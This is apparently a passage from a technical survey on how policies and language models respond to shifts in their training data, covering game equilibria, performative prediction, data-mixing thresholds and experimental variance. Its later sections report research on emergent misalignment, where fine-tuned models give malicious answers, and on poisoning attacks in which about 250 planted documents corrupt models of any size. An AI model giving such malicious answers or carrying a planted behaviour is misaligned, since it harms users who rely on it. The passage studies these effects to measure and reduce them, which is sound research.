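Arditti and colleagues find a similar conflict in a network of seven agents. Each agent gains 1 for every neighbour that makes a different choice and loses 1 for every neighbour that makes the same choice. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, 12, one agent could switch without lowering its payoff, so an arbitrarily small error can break the equilibrium. Another equilibrium has a total payoff of 8 but withstands errors of up to 1.

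When agents instead want to match their neighbours, the equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice are the most robust and have the highest total payoff. The agent with the weakest connections limits how robust these equilibria are. If one agent has a single neighbour, the equilibrium withstands errors of up to 1, however many neighbours the others have.

A weaker requirement is that equilibria move only a little. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) studies two-player games in which, after each payoff changes by at most κ, every equilibrium is within total variation distance D of an original one. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and both agents play an equilibrium of the changed game, each earns within 2D of its payoff at some original equilibrium. These games therefore have the property that the cooperation game lacks at x = 0.01.

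The requirement is only that every new equilibrium lie near an old one, so an old one may vanish. The cooperation game satisfies it at x = 0, because after a small payoff change, every equilibrium is still close to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. But any increase in x leaves no equilibrium near mutual cooperation. Such borderline games are rare. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Doraszelski and Escobar that almost all Markov games have finitely many equilibria, and that nearby games have equilibria close to each of these. But a shift can still move the estimated game across a borderline case, and the 2010 result does not specify how small a shift must be to avoid this.

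### Continuous actions

If agents choose from a continuous range, such as prices or speeds, an arbitrarily small payoff error can dislodge any equilibrium. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) constructs errors that are small but change steeply with the agent's choice. For example, suppose an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and earns a, so its best choice is 1. Subtracting κ·exp(2(a − 1)/κ) from its payoff changes the payoff by at most κ, but changes the slope at a = 1 from 1 to −1, so a slightly lower choice is now better.

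The dislodged equilibrium may move only slightly. With κ = 0.001, the best choice in the example falls from 1 to about 0.9997. Losing an equilibrium in this strict sense is much less serious than losing cooperation, where the next equilibrium is far away and much worse.

Lotidis and colleagues therefore measure the size of an error by how much it changes the slopes of the payoffs. An equilibrium stays in place under all small errors if and only if it lies at a corner of the set of possible actions and every feasible move away from it lowers some agent's payoff at a nonzero rate. The choice a = 1 meets this condition and stays in place under any slope error smaller than 1. A peak in the middle of the range never meets it, so small errors can move the peak. For example, if the payoff is −(a − ½)², a slope error of 0.01 moves the best choice from 0.5 to 0.505.

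They also prove that agents can learn these robust equilibria from noisy data. Under the learning rule they study, "follow the regularized leader", each agent adds up its past estimates of its payoff slope and picks the action that scores highest against this total after subtracting a penalty. If the agents start close enough to a robust equilibrium and take small enough steps, they converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. With persistent noise and steps of constant size, the agents almost never converge to an equilibrium in the interior. For one equilibrium that lies on the boundary but isn't robust, the agent always converges to it under one penalty and never under another.

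The requirement to start close enough to an equilibrium can be hard to meet. If the agents in the cooperation game adjust their probabilities of cooperating, both equilibria are robust at x = −0.01. But if both agents start by cooperating 95% of the time, they are below the 99% needed to make cooperation the better choice, so without noise they learn to defect. The theory also covers local equilibria, where no agent gains by a small change of action but one might gain by a large change.

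### Policies that shape their own training data

So far, we have assumed that policies do not influence the data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Let θ be a policy's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data after the policy is deployed. Retraining replaces θ with the parameters that minimize expected loss on D(θ). A policy is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

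Suppose a shop forecasts the daily sales of a product and stocks its shelf accordingly, and a fuller shelf attracts more buyers. With a forecast of θ, sales average a + s·θ. The sensitivity s is the change in average sales for each unit added to the forecast. If the shop minimises squared error and has plenty of data, its next forecast equals average sales, so each round of retraining changes

θ → a + s·θ.

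With a = 50 and s = 0.5, a forecast of 60 becomes 80, then 90, then 95, and approaches the stable forecast a/(1 − s) = 100. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by s, so the forecasts converge if s is between −1 and 1. They move farther from the stable forecast each round if s is above 1, and also alternate above and below it if s is below −1.

Feedback also changes the effect of an error in the records. Suppose a faulty till adds one unit to each day's recorded sales. The table shows how much this raises the forecast compared with accurate records.

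| Sensitivity s | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 6.11 | Grows without limit |

For s between −1 and 1, feedback multiplies the error by 1/(1 − s) in the long run. With a = 10 and s = 0.9, the faulty till raises the stable forecast from 100 to 110. The fuller shelf raises true sales to 109, so the forecast is only one unit too high, and a check of its accuracy won't reveal that the shop stocks ten more units than it would with accurate records.

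### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of the shop's condition. Let s be the largest ratio of the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) to the distance between θ and θ′. Let the loss be λ-strongly convex, and let its slope in θ change by at most β per unit of change in either the data or θ. Retraining then converges to a unique stable policy if

s < λ/β.

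The reasoning combines two steps. Changing the deployed policy by d shifts the data by at most s·d. As with regularised learning, a shift of that size moves the minimiser by at most β/λ times as much. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two policies by at most sβ/λ, which is below 1. For squared error λ equals β, so the condition is s < 1. If the records also carry a Wasserstein shift of size ε in every round, the same two steps show that the stable policy moves by at most

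βε / (λ − sβ),

which is exactly how far the shop's forecast moves.

Retraining can fail without any one of these assumptions. A route planner shows why strong convexity matters. Two roads each take 20 minutes plus 20 minutes times their share of the traffic. If all traffic took road A yesterday, A took 40 minutes and B took 20, so the planner sends everyone to B today and back to A tomorrow. The planner's objective is linear in the share x that it sends to A, so when yesterday's times differ, the objective is minimized by sending all traffic to one road. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure, in which retraining cycles for any positive sensitivity, however small.

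A penalty on uneven splits can stop the cycle. Suppose the planner minimises average travel time plus (λ/2)(x − ½)². Each retraining then multiplies the distance of x from ½ by −40/λ, as long as x stays between 0 and 1. With λ = 80, the planner sends 100% of traffic to A, then 25%, then 62.5%, and approaches an even split. With λ = 20, each correction is twice the imbalance, so the planner still alternates between sending all traffic to A and sending none.

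Real learners have finite samples and often take small steps instead of minimising the loss completely. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require s to be below λ/(2β), and the number of data points they need grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in each point. For data with ten coordinates, halving the permitted distance from the stable policy multiplies the sample size by about 1,000. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step per deployment, also converges if s is below λ/β. A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) removes the need for this convexity by using a different assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

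### A stable policy may not be the best one

A performatively stable policy is the best response to the data it produces, but another policy might score better on the data that it produces itself. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast influences the outcome of a coin toss. If, for instance, a forecast of ½ + θ leads to heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, the stable value is θ = 0.25, because the forecast and the true probability are then both 0.75. But θ = ⅓ has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. The forecast is then 0.83 and the true probability only 0.77, so the forecast is less well calibrated, but it scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

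For strongly convex losses, the distance between any stable policy and any optimal one is at most 2Ls/λ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when the data reacts only weakly to the policy.

### Thresholds in the feedback, and mixtures of models

When people's responses to a policy change abruptly at a threshold, there can be no stable policy. Suppose a school helps pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below ½, and, in an extreme case, pupils graduate only if they get help. If the school predicts 0, everyone gets help and graduates, so it retrains to 1. Nobody then gets help, everyone fails, and it retrains to 0. Perdomo and colleagues use the same example to show that retraining can cycle forever. Such thresholds occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence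 that graduation rates among public school students in Wisconsin jump at the cutoff for extra support.

Even where stable policies exist, they can be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo report a recent proof that finding one is PPAD-complete once sβ/λ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. The problem is then as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, which has no known efficient general method. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still lists strong convexity, smoothness and limited sensitivity as the conditions for retraining to converge.

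Farina and Perdomo avoid these conditions by letting the learner randomise over several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over T rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. If a learner runs such an algorithm and then deploys one of its T models at random, the mixture is stable up to the remaining gap between those two losses. The proof assumes that losses are bounded but assumes nothing about how the data change in response to the deployed model.

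In the school example, the learner can predict the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Starting from 0, its next predictions are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½. About half the outcomes are successes, so no single prediction would do noticeably better than these. With one observation per round, the bound on the remaining gap is about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Randomising alone is not enough, because a school that picked 0 or 1 at random would always be wrong, with a squared error of 1, whereas a constant prediction of ½ would have a squared error of ¼ on the same outcomes.

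A mixture also tolerates errors in the records, in a limited sense. If errors shift every round's data by a Wasserstein distance of ε and the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the data, they add at most 2Lε to the gap, by the same argument that limited SAA's regret to 2Δ. As with approximate equilibria, this bound limits what the learner could gain by switching to another model, but not how far the mixture moves or how much worse the outcomes become for the people involved.

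### Several learners and several steps

Learners that are stable on their own can be unstable together. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) describes settings where each learner's data depend on all the learners' policies, such as navigation apps that share roads. For example, suppose two neighbouring shops both retrain their forecasts, and a fuller shelf in either shop attracts buyers to both. Each shop's average sales are a constant plus 0.6 times its own forecast plus c times its neighbour's.

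If the neighbour's forecast stays fixed, an error of one unit in a shop's records eventually raises its forecast by 2.5. If both shops retrain and c = 0.3, the same error eventually raises its forecast by 5.7 and the neighbour's by 4.3, although the neighbour's own records are accurate. With c = 0.5, the distance between the sum of the two forecasts and its stable value grows by 10% every round, and both forecasts move away without limit. If the shops compete for the same buyers and c = −0.5, the difference between their forecasts moves away from its stable value at that rate instead.

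Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to several learners, using essentially the same proof, and also to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. Each learner can therefore reach a mixture that it has no reason to replace with a single model. This condition again concerns only what each learner could gain alone, so it does not prevent joint losses like the one in the cooperation game.

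Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic brought performative prediction into reinforcement learning in 2023. In this setting, deploying a policy can change the environment, for instance when other drivers adapt to an automated car. The single-agent bound for a wrong transition kernel still applies if this change is treated as the error. If costs lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and deployment changes the kernel by only 0.001, the bound permits a loss of up to 19.8 out of a possible 100 for a policy that was optimal under the old kernel. Retraining may also never settle on one policy, because without a penalty an optimal policy can change abruptly when two actions tie, as the route planner's does.

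## What have experiments with neural networks found?

A neural network's average loss over a broad domain usually changes smoothly with the mixture of training data. Rare harmful behaviour and recall of particular facts can change far more abruptly. In the clearest experiment, raising one source's share of the training data from 30% to 40% increased a language model's recall of that source from almost nothing to about 80%.

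Most of these experiments change the training distribution and keep the evaluation fixed, so they measure F_n directly. When the training data mixes two sources that never produce the same document, changing one source's share by 0.1 is a total variation shift of 0.1. Language models train on billions of tokens (words or fragments of words), so the general bounds on F_n rule out nothing at these sample sizes.

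### A threshold in what language models remember

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web pages. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. These values are random, so a model can only learn them by memorising them. The wording and sentence order change each time a biography recurs. Gu and colleagues trained Pythia models, which are open language models, on 32 billion tokens of this mixture. They then gave each model the start of a sentence about a person and counted how often it completed the fact exactly.

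The table shows the results for models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies. Each row is an average over three runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.

| Share of biographies | Facts recalled | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
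| 0.40 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

Random guessing scores 0.44%, so the models learned nothing measurable about the people at ratios up to 0.20. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had an even sharper threshold. Its recall rose from 0.45% at a ratio of 0.3 to about 80% at 0.4, an average slope of 8, compared with about 4 for the 70-million-parameter models at their steepest.

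At a ratio of 0.2, recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and the larger model four times as long. For the smaller model, the training needed to reach a given recall grew in proportion to 1/r as the ratio r fell from 0.8 to 0.4, and much faster below that. At r = 0.25, it needed more than twice as much training to reach 40% recall as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

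The threshold also appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which trained on fewer biographies and fewer tokens. Small models trained to find the largest of 30 numbers, a task that doesn't depend on memorised facts, also failed below some ratio and succeeded above it. At a ratio of 0.5, a 70-million-parameter model solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10^60 possible lists, so the model must have learned a procedure rather than memorised the answers.

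Exact-match scoring can itself create a threshold, because a model that gradually assigns more probability to the right answer still scores zero until that answer becomes its first choice. Gu and colleagues therefore also measured validation loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token in a separate set of texts. Validation loss reflects partial progress, and it showed the same transition.

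### Why a model with enough capacity can still learn nothing

The biographies would fit easily into the models that failed to learn them. Earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 70 million parameters could store about 140 million bits. The random values in 320,000 biographies amount to only about 15 million bits.

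Gu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing training to packing a knapsack with the goods worth most per kilogram. They assume that a fully trained model uses its capacity of M bits to minimize its average loss on the whole mixture. Storing one more bit of the biographies lowers this loss by r·p, where p is how often each fact appears within the biographies. All facts are equally common, so each bit lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored every fact.

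Web text is different because some of its patterns are far more common than others. The first bits spent on it lower the loss a lot, and later ones lower it less. If a model that spends m bits on web text has a web loss of C + A·m^(−α), the biographies become worth storing only when

r·p > (1 − r)·α·A·M^(−(α+1)).

Below this threshold, the optimal model uses all its capacity for web text. More training cannot change that, because the allocation is already optimal for the mixture. The threshold ratio is roughly proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)), so larger models learn the facts at lower ratios.

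This account predicts that recall rises steeply rather than jumps. Just above the threshold, the model moves only some of its capacity to the biographies, because each bit it takes from web text makes the bits still used for web text more valuable. If the threshold is at a ratio of 0.30, the biographies need 15 million of the model's 140 million bits, and α is 0.283 (Gu and colleagues' estimate for their web text), recall should be complete at a ratio of about 0.33. Recall would truly jump only if the web loss fell in a straight line over some range of capacity.

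Recall rose more slowly than predicted, reaching only 58% at a ratio of 0.45. Training may have been too short, since the account assumes complete training. The model's usable capacity may also be smaller than two bits per parameter, which would widen the predicted transition.

A more direct test also supports the account. Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and, for each model size M, found the frequency below which recall fell under 80%. The account predicts that this frequency is proportional to M^(−(α+1)), with α + 1 equal to 1.283. The measured value was 1.152, so doubling the model's size lowered the required frequency by a factor of 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4.

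The account also implies that discarding biographies can increase the number a model remembers, because each remaining one then appears more often. At a ratio of 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of the facts in the full set of 1.28 million biographies when it trained on all of them. It recalled 1.2% of those facts when it trained on 800,000 of the biographies, and 39.8% when it trained on 720,000. With 320,000 it recalled 23.5%, close to the maximum of 25%, since it had seen only a quarter of the biographies.

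### Why loss usually changes smoothly with the mixture

Many other experiments find no threshold. A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss on each domain, such as books or computer code, from the shares of the domains in its training data. *BiMix* (2024) reports that the loss on a domain follows a power law in that domain's share. *Aioli* (2024) tests the formula

loss on domain i = c_i + b_i·exp(−Σ_j A_ij·p_j),

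where p_j is the share of domain j and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Across six data settings, it explained 99.1% of the variation in loss on average.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) compared several formulas that predict a model's loss from its training mixture, using 64 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures not used for fitting, earlier formulas had average errors in predicted loss of 2.2% to 7.0%, and the best formula proposed in the paper had an error of 1.5%.

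That formula also assumes limited capacity, so limited capacity alone does not produce a threshold. The results differ because of how common the items within a source are. Dai and Zheng assume that the frequencies of skills in each domain follow a power law, from very common to very rare. A model learns only the skills above some frequency. A small increase in the domain's share lowers that cutoff slightly, so the model learns a few more skills. In their approximate solution, the reducible part of the loss on a domain with a small share h is proportional to h^(−b/(b+1)), where b describes how quickly skills become rare. With b = 0.5, an eightfold increase in the share halves the reducible loss.

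The synthetic biographies are an extreme case because all their facts are equally common, so the facts become worth learning at the same ratio and recall rises steeply. In Dai and Zheng's account, each skill is also either learned or not, but the threshold differs between skills, so the average over many skills changes smoothly. Gu and colleagues likewise expect the transition to be less visible in a varied source such as Wikipedia, although a particular fact may still go entirely unlearned.

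A well-fitting mixing law therefore doesn't rule out large changes in which facts a model has learned. Suppose a group of equally common facts accounts for 1% of a domain's loss. If a small shift made a model lose all of them, the domain's loss would rise by about 1%. That rise is smaller than the best formula's average error, but the change would matter a great deal to anyone who needed those facts.

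The two kinds of experiment also differ in how much can be learned about large models from small ones. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes laws in which the mixture changes only the lowest loss that training can approach, and others in which it also changes how fast the loss falls with model size and data. Under the second type, the best mixture can depend on scale. For the biographies, a test with a small model can be entirely uninformative, because recall may be near zero for every mixture that would work well in a larger model.

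### An alternative explanation based on waiting times

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, attributes thresholds to the speed of learning rather than the allocation of capacity. In this account, some skills need several parts of a network to fit together at the same moment, and a partial fit gives no benefit. Such a skill appears after a random wait, which gets longer as useful examples become rarer. If the concentration of useful examples is below a minimum, the skill never appears.

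Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text and tested whether Pythia models learned to recognise the repetition. The models learned to do so in all 10 runs where the concentration of these passages was above a threshold, and in none of the 12 runs where it was below. In other runs, Dong trained the models on ordinary text alone before adding the repeated passages. If this first phase lasted too long, the models never learned to recognise the repetition, although their validation loss fell smoothly throughout.

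The accounts differ on whether the order of the training data matters. If a fully trained model allocates its capacity optimally, its performance should depend only on the overall mixture. In Dong's experiments, however, models learned the skill from the same useful data when it came early in training but not when it came late. This suggests that a temporary fault in a data source could do permanent damage. The evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one independent researcher's preprint and some comparisons use only two or three runs. Gu and colleagues shuffled their sources together, so their results do not test the effect of order.

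### What share of bad examples spreads misbehaviour?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measured what share of the training examples must be bad to cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones, then scored its answers to 44 unrelated questions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples, and its effect was mild.

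Wang and colleagues found that the model's internal activity changed before its answers did. They tracked a pattern of activity that normally accompanies the speech of morally questionable characters. This pattern became clearly stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. They warn that 25% bad examples is not a safe lower limit, because earlier studies had altered models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

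The threshold also depends on how the test questions are asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer like code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
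|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Both models look robust to almost any share of bad data when asked plain questions, but some misalignment appears on code-like questions even when 5% of the training data is insecure code. The same training shift can thus have a small or large effect on F_n, depending on the evaluation distribution.

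Averaging over questions hides differences between them. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, while on others it appeared abruptly above some share. To check whether the decline could be due to chance, they trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

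A figure such as 25% therefore applies only to one combination of model, dataset and test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in very different ways. They also note that the rates depend on the questions, the judge (usually another language model) and the cut-off scores.

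The share of bad examples in the training data does not determine their effect, even when everything else stays fixed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples can lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples are removed. The size of a shift limits how much performance can change but does not determine whether it rises or falls.

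Some of the measured misalignment may not come from the bad content. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless statements of preference, collected 1,200 answers from each and excluded the incoherent ones. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 4.5% did. The paper cites a rate of 4.0% from another study that used misaligned code. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on correct advice, under a stricter grader. An experiment on bad data therefore needs a control group that receives the same amount of harmless fine-tuning.

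The amount of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with over 200 billion parameters. The models learned their assigned task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and preserved over 90% of the task performance.

Diluting the training data with unrelated conversations is a less reliable way to reduce misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that doing so reduced misalignment slightly for some kinds of bad advice but did not eliminate it.

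### The number or the share of corrupted documents

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples, so their experiment cannot show whether the share of bad examples matters or their number (25% is 1,500 examples). A company could dilute bad data by adding good data, but this would help only if the share matters, because it leaves the number of bad examples unchanged.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments with documents planted in training data to corrupt a model. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on an amount of data suited to its size. In all of them, 250 corrupted documents had a similar effect, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the corrupted documents were a much smaller share of their data.

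For n documents, the shift in total variation is 250/n. As n grows, the shift goes to zero but the effect stays about the same, so no single Lipschitz constant can hold for every sample size. This is consistent with the bound Bnε, since nε is always 250. These models behave more like the learner that withdraws a product after a single accident report than like the shop's majority vote.

The biographies seem to show the opposite, because a model saw each fact thousands of times and learned nothing when their share of the data was too low. The findings may still be compatible, because larger models need a lower frequency. If the required frequency is proportional to M^(−1.152), where M is model size, as Gu and colleagues measured, and the amount of data grows in proportion to M, then the required number of appearances is proportional to M^(−0.152). That number would be nearly constant, falling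 only by a factor of 1.6 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

This calculation assumes that a planted behaviour follows the same law as a memorised fact, which no experiment has established in this setting. It also depends on models growing along with their data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the same pattern in fine-tuning, which suggests that model growth is not the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that a planted behaviour needs little capacity and rarely conflicts with the clean data, whereas 320,000 biographies need millions of bits. Training one model size on increasing amounts of clean data, with a fixed number of extra documents of each kind, would distinguish between these explanations.

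### Separating the effect of the data from the random seed

Two runs on the same data can produce different policies, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. If an experimenter trains once on P and once on Q, the difference in scores reflects both the shift and this random variation.

For the 70-million-parameter models that learned biographies, average recall rose by 20 percentage points between ratios of 0.30 and 0.35. The standard error of this difference, based on three runs at each ratio, is about 2.3 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the rise. The runs also show that recall in individual models rises gradually. If each model recalled either nothing or 58% of the facts, an average of 27.5% would come with a standard deviation of about 29 points, ten times the observed one. Gu and colleagues could not repeat all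 their experiments in this way.

Reinforcement learning results need more care because they vary more between runs. *CODS* (2026) studies offline reinforcement learning. Its method uses the errors in a learner's value estimates to select a small part of a large pool of recorded experience. The table compares average scores on four simulated robot tasks.

| Task | Random 10% of the pool | Selected 5% | Whole pool |
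|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50.4 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 33.4 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| Hopper | 44.0 | 60.8 | 66.3 |
| AntMaze | 10.1 | 49.7 | 61.2 |

On every task, the selected data led to a better policy than twice as much random data. The difference was largest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

*CODS* uses a nested design to separate the sources of variation. For each of four combinations of dataset and learning algorithm, it selects data several times with different seeds, then trains several policies on each selection. Policies trained on the same selection can differ only because of the training seed. If the averages for different selections differ by more than this training noise explains, the excess comes from the selection. The combination of dataset and algorithm accounted for 71% of the variance, the selection seed for 17% and the training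 seed for 12%.

Given these shares, repeating both the data selection and the training reduces uncertainty more than repeating the training alone. If the total variance is 100, five selections with three training runs each leave a variance of 17/5 + 12/15, or 4.2, in the average score for one combination. Fifteen training runs on a single selection leave 17 + 12/15, or 17.8. An experimenter who repeats only the training will therefore underestimate the uncertainty, because all the runs share one random draw of the data. The 71% share is not the effect of the data alone, because each combination pairs a different task with one of three algorithms.

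*ROAD* (2026) varies the mixing ratio for agents that learn first from recordings and then from their own experience. Changing the ratio between 0 and 0.5 moved the score by several points on most of the maze tasks, and by much more on one version of the smallest maze.

| Mixing ratio | Average score | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 63.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 15.8 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
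| 0.3 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| 0.4 | 46.5 | 21.8 |
| 0.5 | 16.1 | 8.5 |

The fall between 0.1 and 0.2 is several times as large as the spread at either ratio, so it looks like an effect of the ratio. The partial recovery at 0.3 is much less certain. We would expect a spread of 33 around an average of 38 if some runs solved the maze and others failed. The average can then change gradually with the ratio even though each run either succeeds or fails, as with the shop's survey.

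*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) trained policies on 114 datasets and found that training settings, the effort spent on tuning them and random seeds affect both the scores and the ranking of algorithms. If an experimenter tunes the settings on P and reuses them on Q, part of the measured loss may come from settings that no longer suit the data. Tuning separately for each mixture, with the same effort, removes this part of the loss. But a company that doesn't notice its data source drifting will keep its old settings, so an estimate of its loss should include the effect of the mismatch.

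## How can sensitivity be measured and reduced?

The most direct way to measure a learner's sensitivity is to shift its training data, retrain it and score the new policy. This takes many training runs, so analysts often test a finished policy or use derivatives instead, but these methods can miss a jump in F_n. To reduce sensitivity, designers can train the learner for the worst distribution near its data, or choose the training distribution themselves. Training for the worst distribution limits large losses, but it can also create a jump that ordinary training would not.

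### The stability index

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, ask how far the environment must move before a finished policy becomes unacceptable. Let R be the cost of one run of the policy, and let y be the highest average cost that its operator would tolerate. The stability index is

I(y) = the smallest KL(Q‖P) among all distributions Q under which R averages at least y.

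A higher index means a more stable policy. The operator only has to specify a tolerable cost, which is easier than specifying a plausible KL divergence.

Suppose two delivery routes each cost €1 per trip on average, and the operator tolerates an average of up to €1.50. Route A costs nothing on half of trips and €2 on the other half. Route B costs nothing on 90% of trips and €10 on the rest. Route A reaches the limit when the share of expensive trips rises from 50% to 75%, which gives an index of 0.131. Route B reaches it when that share rises from 10% to 15%, which gives an index of 0.012. In general, the smallest harmful shift multiplies the probability of each cost R by a factor proportional to e^(λR), with λ just large enough to raise the average to the limit y. The index therefore depends mainly on the most expensive outcomes.

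Namkoong and colleagues tested the index on models that predict whether a low-income American has recently visited a doctor. They trained three models on survey data from 2015 and set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the best model's error. The index covered shifts in only a few variables, such as employment and health status.

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability index |
|---|---|---|
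| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |

The boosted trees and the random forest had almost the same error in 2015. On data from the following years, up to 2018, the boosted trees became much less accurate while the random forest's accuracy held steady. Namkoong and colleagues found that the boosted trees relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed a lot over time. The index correctly ranked the boosted trees last, but its values poorly reflected the size of the differences. The random forest's index was only slightly higher than the boosted trees', and logistic regression had a much higher index but did only about as well as the random forest in later years.

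The index is also hard to estimate because it depends on high costs that may be rare in a sample. For costs whose probability falls off roughly like e^(−σR), Namkoong and colleagues prove that the best achievable error shrinks like 1/√n for moderate limits and more slowly for high ones. With σ = 1 and a limit of 4, halving the error takes more than 16 times as much data, instead of four times. If σ is unknown, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/ln n, so halving the error can require going from a thousand observations to a million. If every observed cost is below the limit y, the estimated index is infinite, so a delivery robot that happened not to fall during its test runs would look perfectly stable.

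The index keeps the policy fixed and shifts the distribution used to evaluate it, so it doesn't measure how sensitive F_n is to shifts in the training data. We can measure that by finding how far the training data can shift before F_n falls to a chosen level. Suppose the baker wants an expected performance of at least 0.6, and customers request the cake on 80% of days. With three records, performance falls to 0.6 when the records understate the request rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 28 points for 101 records. We can calculate these margins because the baker's rule has a simple formula. For most learners, finding them requires retraining under many candidate shifts.

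### Influence functions and data removal

Influence functions estimate how a change in the training data would affect the result, without retraining. Every data point starts with a weight of 1, and its influence score is the rate at which the result changes as that weight rises. Removing the point lowers its weight to 0, so the result changes by about minus the influence score. The estimate for removing several points is minus the sum of their scores.

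If the result is an average of n measurements, the score of a measurement z is (z − average)/n. For a measurement 10 mm above the average of 100 measurements, the score gives an estimated drop of 0.1 mm in the average when that measurement is removed. The exact drop is 0.101 mm. For a model that minimises a smooth loss, the score can be calculated from the slope of that point's loss and the curvature of the total loss at the fitted parameters, so one trained model is enough to calculate the scores of all n points.

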